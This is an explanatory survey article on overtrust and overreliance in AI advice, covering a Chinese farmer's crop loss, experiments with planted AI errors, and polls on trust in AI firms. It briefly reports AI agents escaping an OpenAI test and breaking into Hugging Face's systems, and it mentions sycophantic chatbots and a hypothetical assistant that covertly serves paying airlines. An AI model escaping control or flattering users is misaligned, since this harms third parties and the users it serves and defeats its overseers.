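# Overtrust in AI systems and remedies for excessive deference to experts

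## What does it mean to trust an AI system too much?

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust in an AI system, or in the company that makes it, beyond what the evidence about either supports. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1997 the researchers Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in people's use of automation: misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. The subject now includes people who ask a language model (a system trained on text that answers in ordinary language) about their health, their code or their marriage. It also overlaps with the long-standing philosophical question of when a person should believe something because an expert says so.

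A plain case of overtrust occurred in eastern China in July 2026, when Wu, a 67-year-old sesame farmer near Chuzhou in Anhui province, asked an AI app how to rid his crop of weeds and insects. The app gave him a complete plan for spraying two herbicides and two insecticides from the air. He sprayed 150 mu (about 10 hectares), and by the next day the weeds and the sesame were both dying, the sesame faster. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the chat log and Wu's words. Wu had used the app for more than a year. He half doubted it at first, but he found its answers on fertiliser and pesticide fairly thorough and eventually followed it entirely. He had never noticed the small-print warning at the top of the conversation that AI output may contain errors and needs checking.

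One of the herbicides, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant. Diario UNO's *Perdió 25 hectáreas de cultivos en agricultura* points out that no independent investigation has shown that fomesafen alone destroyed the crop. The loss of 150,000 yuan (about 21,000 dollars) is Wu's own estimate. Still, agricultural technicians told the Chinese reporter that spraying fomesafen over a whole field is certain to kill the crop, so the advice was bad even if other things also went wrong.

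### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, so "too much" could describe either Wu's attitude to the app or what he did with its answer. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something based on a view of its competence and, for people and firms, of their intentions. Reliance is the act of following advice or accepting an output, whatever the person feels about the source. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance strictly as an action. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, regardless of her feelings about the tool and even if she had the expertise to do otherwise.

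Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the thing or person one trusts. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the user's perception of it, and model how the user forms that perception. A user cannot see directly how reliable a system is, so she infers it from cues, such as her own experience of its answers or a certificate from a testing body. Her estimate will be accurate only if relevant cues are available and she notices them and uses them well. Wu gave too much weight to a year of good answers about when to fertilise, which were only weak evidence that the system would be right about which herbicides sesame survives, and he missed the small print.

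Engineers can make a system more accurate or safer, but they cannot build trust into it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust comes from people's impressions, and people may misjudge a good system as easily as a bad one.

Some philosophers think that talk of trusting AI is confused. In their view, trusting someone means expecting good will from them or expecting them to keep a commitment. A program has no good will and makes no commitments, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things one can trust, whether or not they should. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is a good reason for psychologists to keep using the word, but it does not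 refute the philosophers' claim about what trust is.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, challenge the claim more directly. They concede that AI systems lack motives, but argue that people need to trust each other partly because of uncertainty, and that anyone dealing with an opaque and partly autonomous system also faces plenty of uncertainty. They also draw on the idea that a user may trust a system derivatively, by trusting the people who built it. This second argument seems stronger, since developers do have motives and can break their word.

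### Two targets of trust and two grounds for it

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, hold that a user of an AI assistant places trust in both the assistant and its developer, and does so on two grounds, competence and alignment. Competence means having the capabilities to do what one is supposed to do, and alignment means a fit with the user's values and interests. Trust can therefore be misplaced in four ways, because the user can be wrong about the competence or the alignment of either the assistant or the developer.

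Wu overestimated the assistant's competence. Manzini and colleagues think this kind of error is especially dangerous when people use an assistant for high-risk tasks outside their expertise, such as managing their finances, because they may lack the knowledge to challenge its answers. Marketing can inflate users' expectations, and fluent output can be believable even when false.

Users can also overestimate the developer's competence by assuming that the company knows how to make the product safe. Manzini and colleagues say that research on trust in AI often neglects this. In Wu's case, a customer service worker told the Chinese reporter that the app has no knowledge base of its own and assembles its answers from public information on the internet. Had Wu known that, he would have had reason to doubt its advice on herbicides, however many good answers it had given about fertiliser.

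Their example of misplaced trust in an assistant's alignment is a medical assistant that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further for a special purpose) on a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses. Its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe, while the user expects it to be as committed to her health as a doctor should be. This failure could also be called incompetence, and in practice competence and alignment will often be hard to separate as grounds for trusting a machine.

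A user can trust an AI system's developer too much even when the system works well. Suppose she thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. The assistant may be excellent at its job, and the developer has made no mistake, but the user's interests conflict with the developer's. She is badly placed to discover this because the developer knows what the system optimises for and she does not. A long run of accurate answers gives her little evidence of what the system optimises for.

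People often deal with strangers without knowing their motives. A patient arriving at a hospital usually knows nothing about the staff's values and relies on professional norms, certification and the law. Some philosophers call this reliance confidence, to distinguish it from trust. Manzini and colleagues conclude that where a developer's interests may conflict with the user's, assurances of this kind should replace much of the trust the user would otherwise need.

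### Counting errors in both directions

Experiments measure reliance one answer at a time. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling the two apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice and found that 13 measured overreliance, while only eight measured underreliance under that name. A simple example shows why readers of such experiments need both measures.

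Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. For each answer, two users decide whether to accept it or give the opposite one. User A accepts 78 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The last column shows the results for a user who accepts everything.

| | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
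| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 25% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 2.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Correct at the end (of 100) | 82 | 75 | 80 |

A ends with 82 correct answers because she accepted 78 right ones and overturned 4 wrong ones. B accepted 60 right ones and overturned 15 wrong ones, for a total of 75. B overrelies far less than A but does worse than both A and someone who never questions the system. Moving from A's habits to B's would mean accepting 11 fewer wrong answers but rejecting 18 more right ones. A fall in overreliance is therefore not by itself an improvement, and an experimenter who reported only the overreliance rate would count a loss of seven correct answers as a success.

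B is much better than A at judging the answers, though. She accepts 75% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, while A accepts nearly everything. B still gets fewer correct overall because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so she loses more by rejecting right answers than she gains by rejecting wrong ones. If both users had a less accurate system and kept the same rates, B would still get 75 questions in 100 correct, however inaccurate the system was, and A would fall below her once the system was right on fewer than 71.

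The scoring also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, B does better even with the original system. The ratio was surely far higher for Wu, who lost his field by accepting a bad spraying plan, when rejecting a good one would have meant asking a technician.

Another weakness of these rates is that they ignore what the user thought beforehand. Someone who accepts a right answer may have recognized that it was right, or may already have held the same opinion. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures to distinguish these possibilities, and ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis take this approach. The participant answers first, then sees the AI advice, then may change her answer. Relative AI reliance measures how often she switches when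 her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where she and the system agreed at the outset. This tests discernment more cleanly but is less realistic, because people often consult a chatbot when they have no answer of their own.

### Why surveys and experiments can disagree

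A survey question such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" measures attitudes, while an experiment measures behaviour, and Everett and colleagues report mismatches between the two in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, while others call AI untrustworthy but take its advice. For example, in one cross-cultural preprint, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about equally after advice from either.

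Part of the explanation is that trust is only one of the reasons people rely on a system. Schlicker and colleagues note that people may do a job themselves despite having a high opinion of the system if a mistake would be serious, or accept output from a system they think little of because they are short of time or because everyone around them accepts it. Ibrahim and colleagues add the wish to save effort and curiosity about what the system can do. Surveys and experiments also differ in scope. Surveys typically measure an overall impression, while an experiment presents the participant with one answer to one question, and a person may reasonably trust the same system on recipes but not on drug doses. Survey results are even harder to interpret because the scales mix items about willingness to depend on a system with items about how reliable it seems.

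Researchers are still testing whether attitudes and behaviour are linked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both to test the hypothesis that people who relied more on the AI advice would also report more reliance on the system. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the reliance was appropriate. Raees and Papangelis observe that a user may rate a system highly merely because it agrees with her.

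The standard for what is warranted also differs between surveys and experiments. Trust is judged against the user's evidence. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that the user's evidence supports from trust in something that is actually trustworthy, and they use the first sense because evidence is all a user has to go on. A survey showing that most people trust AI, or the firms behind it, therefore cannot establish overtrust without an independent account of how much trust the systems and firms deserve. In an experiment, the standard is usually whether each answer is true, which the experimenter knows and the participant does not.

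Overreliance and overtrust don't always occur together. A person who accepts the one wrong answer in a thousand from a system with a superb record has overrelied on it without necessarily overtrusting it. Someone who believes whatever an untested app tells her has overtrusted it, even if by luck every answer so far has been right. Wu overrelied by any definition. Whether he also overtrusted the app depends a little on whether his evidence includes the warning that was on his screen but that he hadn't read. Even so, the app's record on other farming questions was weak support for following it entirely.

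Ibrahim and colleagues also use a looser standard than whether the answer is true. They count handing over a decision that one should have kept as overreliance. When they had language models classify 1,339 reported AI incidents, the test was whether people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This is a standard of conduct, so a careful user can meet it and still accept a wrong answer. It is useful because it also applies when no one knows the correct answer, as when people take a chatbot's advice on a career or a moral question.

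Wu says he followed the app entirely, which is close to what philosophers call deference: believing something because an authority says it, while giving little or no weight to one's own assessment. An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. Philosophers disagree about how much deference even a genuine authority deserves, and nothing in Wu's year of using the app had shown that it was an authority on herbicides for sesame.

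## Do people rely on AI advice more than its accuracy warrants?

Wu's lost sesame is a single case and cannot show how common his mistake is. Psychologists had studied such mistakes for more than two decades before ChatGPT, under the name automation bias. People rely too much on an automated aid, and scrutinise it less as their trust in it grows. A pilot makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission when she follows the automated aid although her other instruments contradict it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's finding in 2000 that people make fewer errors of commission when someone holds them accountable for accuracy.

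Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in evacuation experiments published in 2016, which a member of the research team describes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust*. A fire alarm went off, people came out into a smoke-filled hallway, and a robot offered to guide them to the exit. The same robot had earlier led some of them to the wrong room. When the researchers made it head away from the exit, people kept following it even though they could see the exit signs.

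Recent experiments indicate that people often accept wrong answers from AI systems when they have no good way of checking them, but also reject or ignore many right ones. The column makes a broader claim, that people trust technology too much because it works most of the time, and that they rarely trust it too little. Its example is that nobody calls for a ban on flying after a plane crash, but airliners have an excellent safety record, so people who go on flying aren't trusting them too much. A burning building is also an odd place to measure everyday trust, since someone in a hurry may follow anything that looks like emergency equipment. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) likewise treats overtrust in AI as the human baseline, based on its authors' research on grave decisions.

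### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale in both cases. The three experiments and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people in total.

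In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant opened the chat for about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident overall, on a 100-point scale, than people working alone, although the assistant was wrong on about half the puzzles. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

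The 80% figure probably exaggerates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and people without an assistant got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

In the same figures, people who had the assistant still solved more puzzles on average, about 51% compared with 46% for those who worked alone, because the assistant was right about half the time. Someone who would have missed a puzzle anyway loses nothing by copying a wrong answer and gains by copying a right one. If people kept using the assistant the same way, access to it would raise scores whenever it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. The participants plainly overrelied on the assistant, but it is less clear that they would have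 scored higher by using it less.

Participants were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and would have scored higher if they had done this better. The table shows how often those who had opened the chat accepted right and wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's three experiments.

| Condition | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
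| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones well only in the last condition, where they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers without becoming warier of its right ones. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, this experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

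In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback by itself. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right. After answering all 30, each participant discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested how that record affected the model's persuasiveness.

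When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive, even though participants had argued with the inaccurate one for about twenty minutes. Earlier studies found that people can sometimes spot a bad human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses are much worse than their own, but this requires some knowledge of the subject. The students in this study did no better than chance, so they had little basis for detecting the model's errors.

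In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 3%. In another experiment with 843 people, when no money was at stake, access to the AI reduced declined answers from 32% to 2% and correct answers from 28% to 11%, and raised wrong answers from 40% to 87%. Participants' confidence, where the researchers measured it, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

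Small stakes changed this a little. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, people in the 843-person experiment consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without AI. Whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically made little difference.

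These experiments establish overreliance but are much weaker evidence of overtrust. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants did not know this, since nobody had told them that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has found chatbots good on films has a decent reason to ask one about a football kit, and to feel surer after getting an answer. People with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. Even this is reasonable for someone who thinks the chatbot's information about films is better than her memory.

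*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, CHI 2026) examined how people behave when they rely too much on a language model. The 77 participants worked with GPT-4 to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, including 11 false details in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. They counted how many of these ended up in participants' finished summaries and plans, and compared rankings made with and without the model. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

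On the trip task, people who overrelied heavily pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Reading the task page carefully at the start was associated with low overreliance. In the survival task, one group of nine hesitated long, questioned the model and then adopted its ranking anyway. Questioning the model was a poor way to check the ranking because the researchers had instructed it to defend the ranking with convincing but false reasons.

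These are correlations, and some are nearly true by definition, since anyone who pastes whole paragraphs unedited will keep the errors in them. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. Liu and colleagues also told participants to complete the tasks with the model and to take the work seriously, or risk lower pay, so some may have pasted the model's text because they thought they were supposed to.

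### Evidence from ordinary use

There is much less evidence from outside experiments. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer to the people they serve. They found few direct studies of how people in real settings handle hallucinations, which are plausible answers that the relevant facts or sources do not support. They drew mostly on related work, including the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Nearly all of the 18 studies they tabulate measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people had doubted it. So when a participant accepts a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether she never suspected it, suspected it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

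Legal cases show that people, including those with professional training, rely on false AI output when their money or careers are at stake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Judges in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had made up. These cases cannot show how often people rely on false output, because lawyers who catch an invented citation before filing aren't sanctioned.

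*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click through to the source. This lack of checking is weak evidence that people rely on the summaries too much, because the summary may be right or the question may not be worth a click.

In medicine, people can believe wrong answers from AI, but they can also fail to benefit from a model capable of giving right ones. Blanchard and colleagues report a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios using leading language models. They had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone and no better than people using their usual resources. Users may have left out important symptoms, or may have seen the right suggestion and passed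 over it. An experiment that only planted wrong answers would not detect this kind of loss.

### Rejecting right answers

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, after finding that people frequently preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks. These findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms but lose much of that trust when they see errors. Jones and colleagues' results fit this account, since participants relied heavily on the model from the early conversations and did so less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Chatbot users who never learn the right answer notice few errors,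 so they have little reason to lose trust.

People may also reject advice without having seen the system make an error. Raees and Papangelis mention people's confidence that they can decide without help, and the belief that the system's advice is inferior. People also give too little weight to advice in general. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, they typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when averaging the two would be more accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and possibly as harmful as overreliance. It describes 2024 work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than people were. Explanations did not eliminate their hesitation.

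Shaw and Nave's experiments provide some of the best evidence of underuse, though they present their results as evidence of surrender. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who had opened the chat rejected 33% of its right answers and only 28% of its wrong ones. The difference is small, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selective people were. Some of the apparent rejections may also come from people who ran out of time, but the results still suggest that users didn't believe everything the AI told them.

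In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the assistant once or never. In the first, people still got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the assistant had the right answer. If they kept the same habits with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69 puzzles in 100. Of the 31 mistakes, about 28 would be on puzzles the assistant could have solved, and only three or four on puzzles where it was wrong. Strictly speaking, failing to ask isn't underreliance, because the user hasn't rejected any advice, but she misses just as many correct answers as if she had.

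*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the groups. This is evidence against assuming that people who trust an adviser more will also rely on it more. The advice may still have had an effect, because advisers could have talked some people into giving and others out of it, leaving the overall result unchanged.

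Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that participants were more guarded about letting an AI act for them than about asking its advice. They showed 121 people three chatbots answering everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. When asked which chatbot they would go to for advice, participants most often chose one that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. In later tasks, the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% for consultation to 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the refusals were wise.

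### What gives a system more authority than its accuracy supports?

A user who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it is presented and where it comes from. Researchers have proposed several features that could lead people to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Experiments support the claim that confident wording increases reliance on AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises two findings by Kim and colleagues. People rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". They may rely on its answers more when it adds an explanation, whereas sources help them reject wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation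 may only make it feel complete. This is plausible, though the experiments measured reliance, not whether answers felt complete.

The effect of fluency by itself is less certain. Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a fluent answer lowers how much people think they need to know before responding. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate this effect from trust in the AI or the convenience of having something to write down. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model persuaded people substantially more than a bare statement of the answer. But a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections, and it can contain flattery, the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion. An experiment on fluency would have to hold all of these fixed and vary only how well the text reads.

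No experiment described here tests whether displayed reasoning does the same. Many chatbots show a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, or a summary of it under a label such as "thinking". Lack and colleagues argue that this display encourages users to see the system as having a mind, and that users may then defer to it if it also seems to know more than they do. Both conditions matter on their account, since people don't let just any human calculate a drug dose. They present no new data and acknowledge that a displayed chain of thought need not increase deference. They cite earlier work suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. That work and the experiments on explanations make their conjecture reasonable, whether or not the displayed steps match how the model reached its answer.

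Researchers have tested humanlike cues more extensively, with mixed results. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) cite experiments by Cohn and colleagues and by Kleinert and colleagues in which the link between such cues and overtrust depended on the context. Bye and Kuhlmann object to policies that treat everyone who relates to a chatbot as naive, and the evidence seems to support them on this narrow point.

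In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and humans only 65% of the time, which is further reason to doubt that seeming human explains most of a chatbot's authority. In the conversations that Maier and colleagues analysed, the chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers and more often gave an opinion and justified their recommendation, which suggests another explanation for their influence. Both studies compared chatbots with ordinary people, so neither shows how a chatbot would compare with a doctor or an agronomist.

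A hospital's or bank's name on a chatbot may raise trust in its answers, but this too is conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues say that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge a system's accuracy, and call the question understudied. Their table of 18 studies doesn't list an organisation's name among the features that researchers varied. A simple test would be to give two groups the same chatbot, with the same errors, and show the hospital's logo to only one group. Even if the logo raised trust, the result would need careful interpretation. An airline's customer has more reason to believe the airline's chatbot than an anonymous one, since the airline controls its own policies and may be held responsible for what the chatbot tells her. That responsibility gives her some protection if the answer is wrong, but doesn't ensure its accuracy.

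Wu's story suggests another cause: people may stop checking answers after a run of good ones. Research on automation supports the idea that scrutiny declines as trust builds, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues complicate it for chatbots. Reliance started high and mainly stayed there when a model proved helpful, rather than rising. A consistently helpful record did make models more persuasive than a mixed one, and this effect was larger for models than for human advisers. However, participants in that experiment saw the correct answers as they went along, and five conversations are very different from a year of advice on fertiliser.

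None of this shows that people stopped checking. *The Decision to Verify* mentions an experiment on medical questions in which people with AI access checked facts less and performed worse. But that finding is about access to AI, not about a history of good answers from it. It is plausible that months of good answers make chatbot users stop checking, but this is still a guess.

### Who overrelies, and on which tasks?

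In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People one standard deviation higher in trust had about three and a half times the odds of doing so. Those one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, had odds about three quarters lower. People with a greater need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, scored better when the assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people high in need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion.

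Trust was the most consistent predictor of how often people followed the assistant. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, trust predicted this, but intelligence and need for cognition did not. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Someone who had just copied five answers from a chatbot may have rated it highly partly because they had copied them, so causation could run in either direction.

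Differences between tasks matter at least as much. Overreliance was severe on questions where people knew little and couldn't check whether they had been right, such as obscure film details and hard physics problems. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models arguing for the truth did better than models arguing for a falsehood only when participants had been very confident of their first answer. People seem to need knowledge of their own before a false argument looks worse to them than a true one. Wu knew little about herbicides, and he got his feedback the next day, when he saw his field dying.

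Most of these experiments used models that are no longer current. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o. Because the researchers planted the errors or picked questions that would produce them, the results show how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often AI systems mislead people. There is no obvious reason people would respond differently if a newer model wrote the wrong answer.

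Newer models give wrong answers less often. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three of them, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but were often right on the others. As a system becomes more accurate, accepting all its answers does less harm on average, and users have better reasons to accept them. But rarer errors also give people fewer chances to learn where the system fails. Newer models may also defend their errors more persuasively. Jones and colleagues cite research in which language models shifted people's political opinions as effectively as expert debaters.

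Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Testing this with a highly accurate system would take a much longer experiment than theirs. If a system makes one error in a hundred answers, a participant who asks six questions has about a 6% chance of seeing an error.

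## Does public trust in AI developers exceed what their record supports?

The experiments described so far measured whether people accept what AI systems tell them. Most of the evidence on whether people trust the companies that build those systems comes from opinion surveys. In the United States, where most of the recent surveys took place, only a minority say they trust these companies to act responsibly, so it is hard to argue that Americans in general overtrust AI developers. But some people do trust them, and even modest trust can be too much if a company's record is bad enough.

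### Trust in the companies

In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how confident they were in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Eight per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. The answers were almost identical in August 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose in the meantime from about a third to about half, although Pew changed the wording of that question. Many Americans seem to have started using chatbots without gaining confidence in the companies that make them.

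Gallup asks whether people trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly. In May 2025, 31% trusted them a lot or some (Gallup, 2025). *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports 27%, and a drop from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot, so it is only partly about developers.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses the question more directly by measuring trust in the leaders of AI companies. It found that 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in them and 45% had none. According to an agency report in Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, the poll ran from 24 to 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

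| Survey | Date | US adults asked | Whom they rated | Some trust or more | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2025 | 3,007 | Businesses using AI | 31% | 69% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 | US companies developing and using AI | 33% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 1,202 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% |

In July 2026, between the last two surveys, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public trust was nine points lower in the later survey, but the incident may not explain the difference, because the two pollsters asked different questions and people may well think worse of "leaders" than of "companies".

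Polls that repeated a question show little change. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a difference that could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

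Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. But people can like the technology while losing faith in the people who run it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

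Evidence from other countries is thinner. Edelman, a public relations firm, runs an annual survey of trust in institutions. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points worldwide going into 2026, and that China was one of the few countries where it rose. Many technology companies don't build AI models, so this too is an indirect measure. Edelman (2025), the firm's chief executive, describes a separate poll on AI in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US, and writes of deep unease about AI's effect on jobs. His firm sells advice on winning public trust, so it has a commercial interest in finding that trust is a problem.

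### Trust in the products

The largest recent survey, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI systems. It ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Researchers at the University of Melbourne carried it out independently, with part of the funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They found that 54% of people were wary of trusting AI systems. The announcement calls these people unwilling to trust AI, which is too strong because the figure includes people who were unsure.

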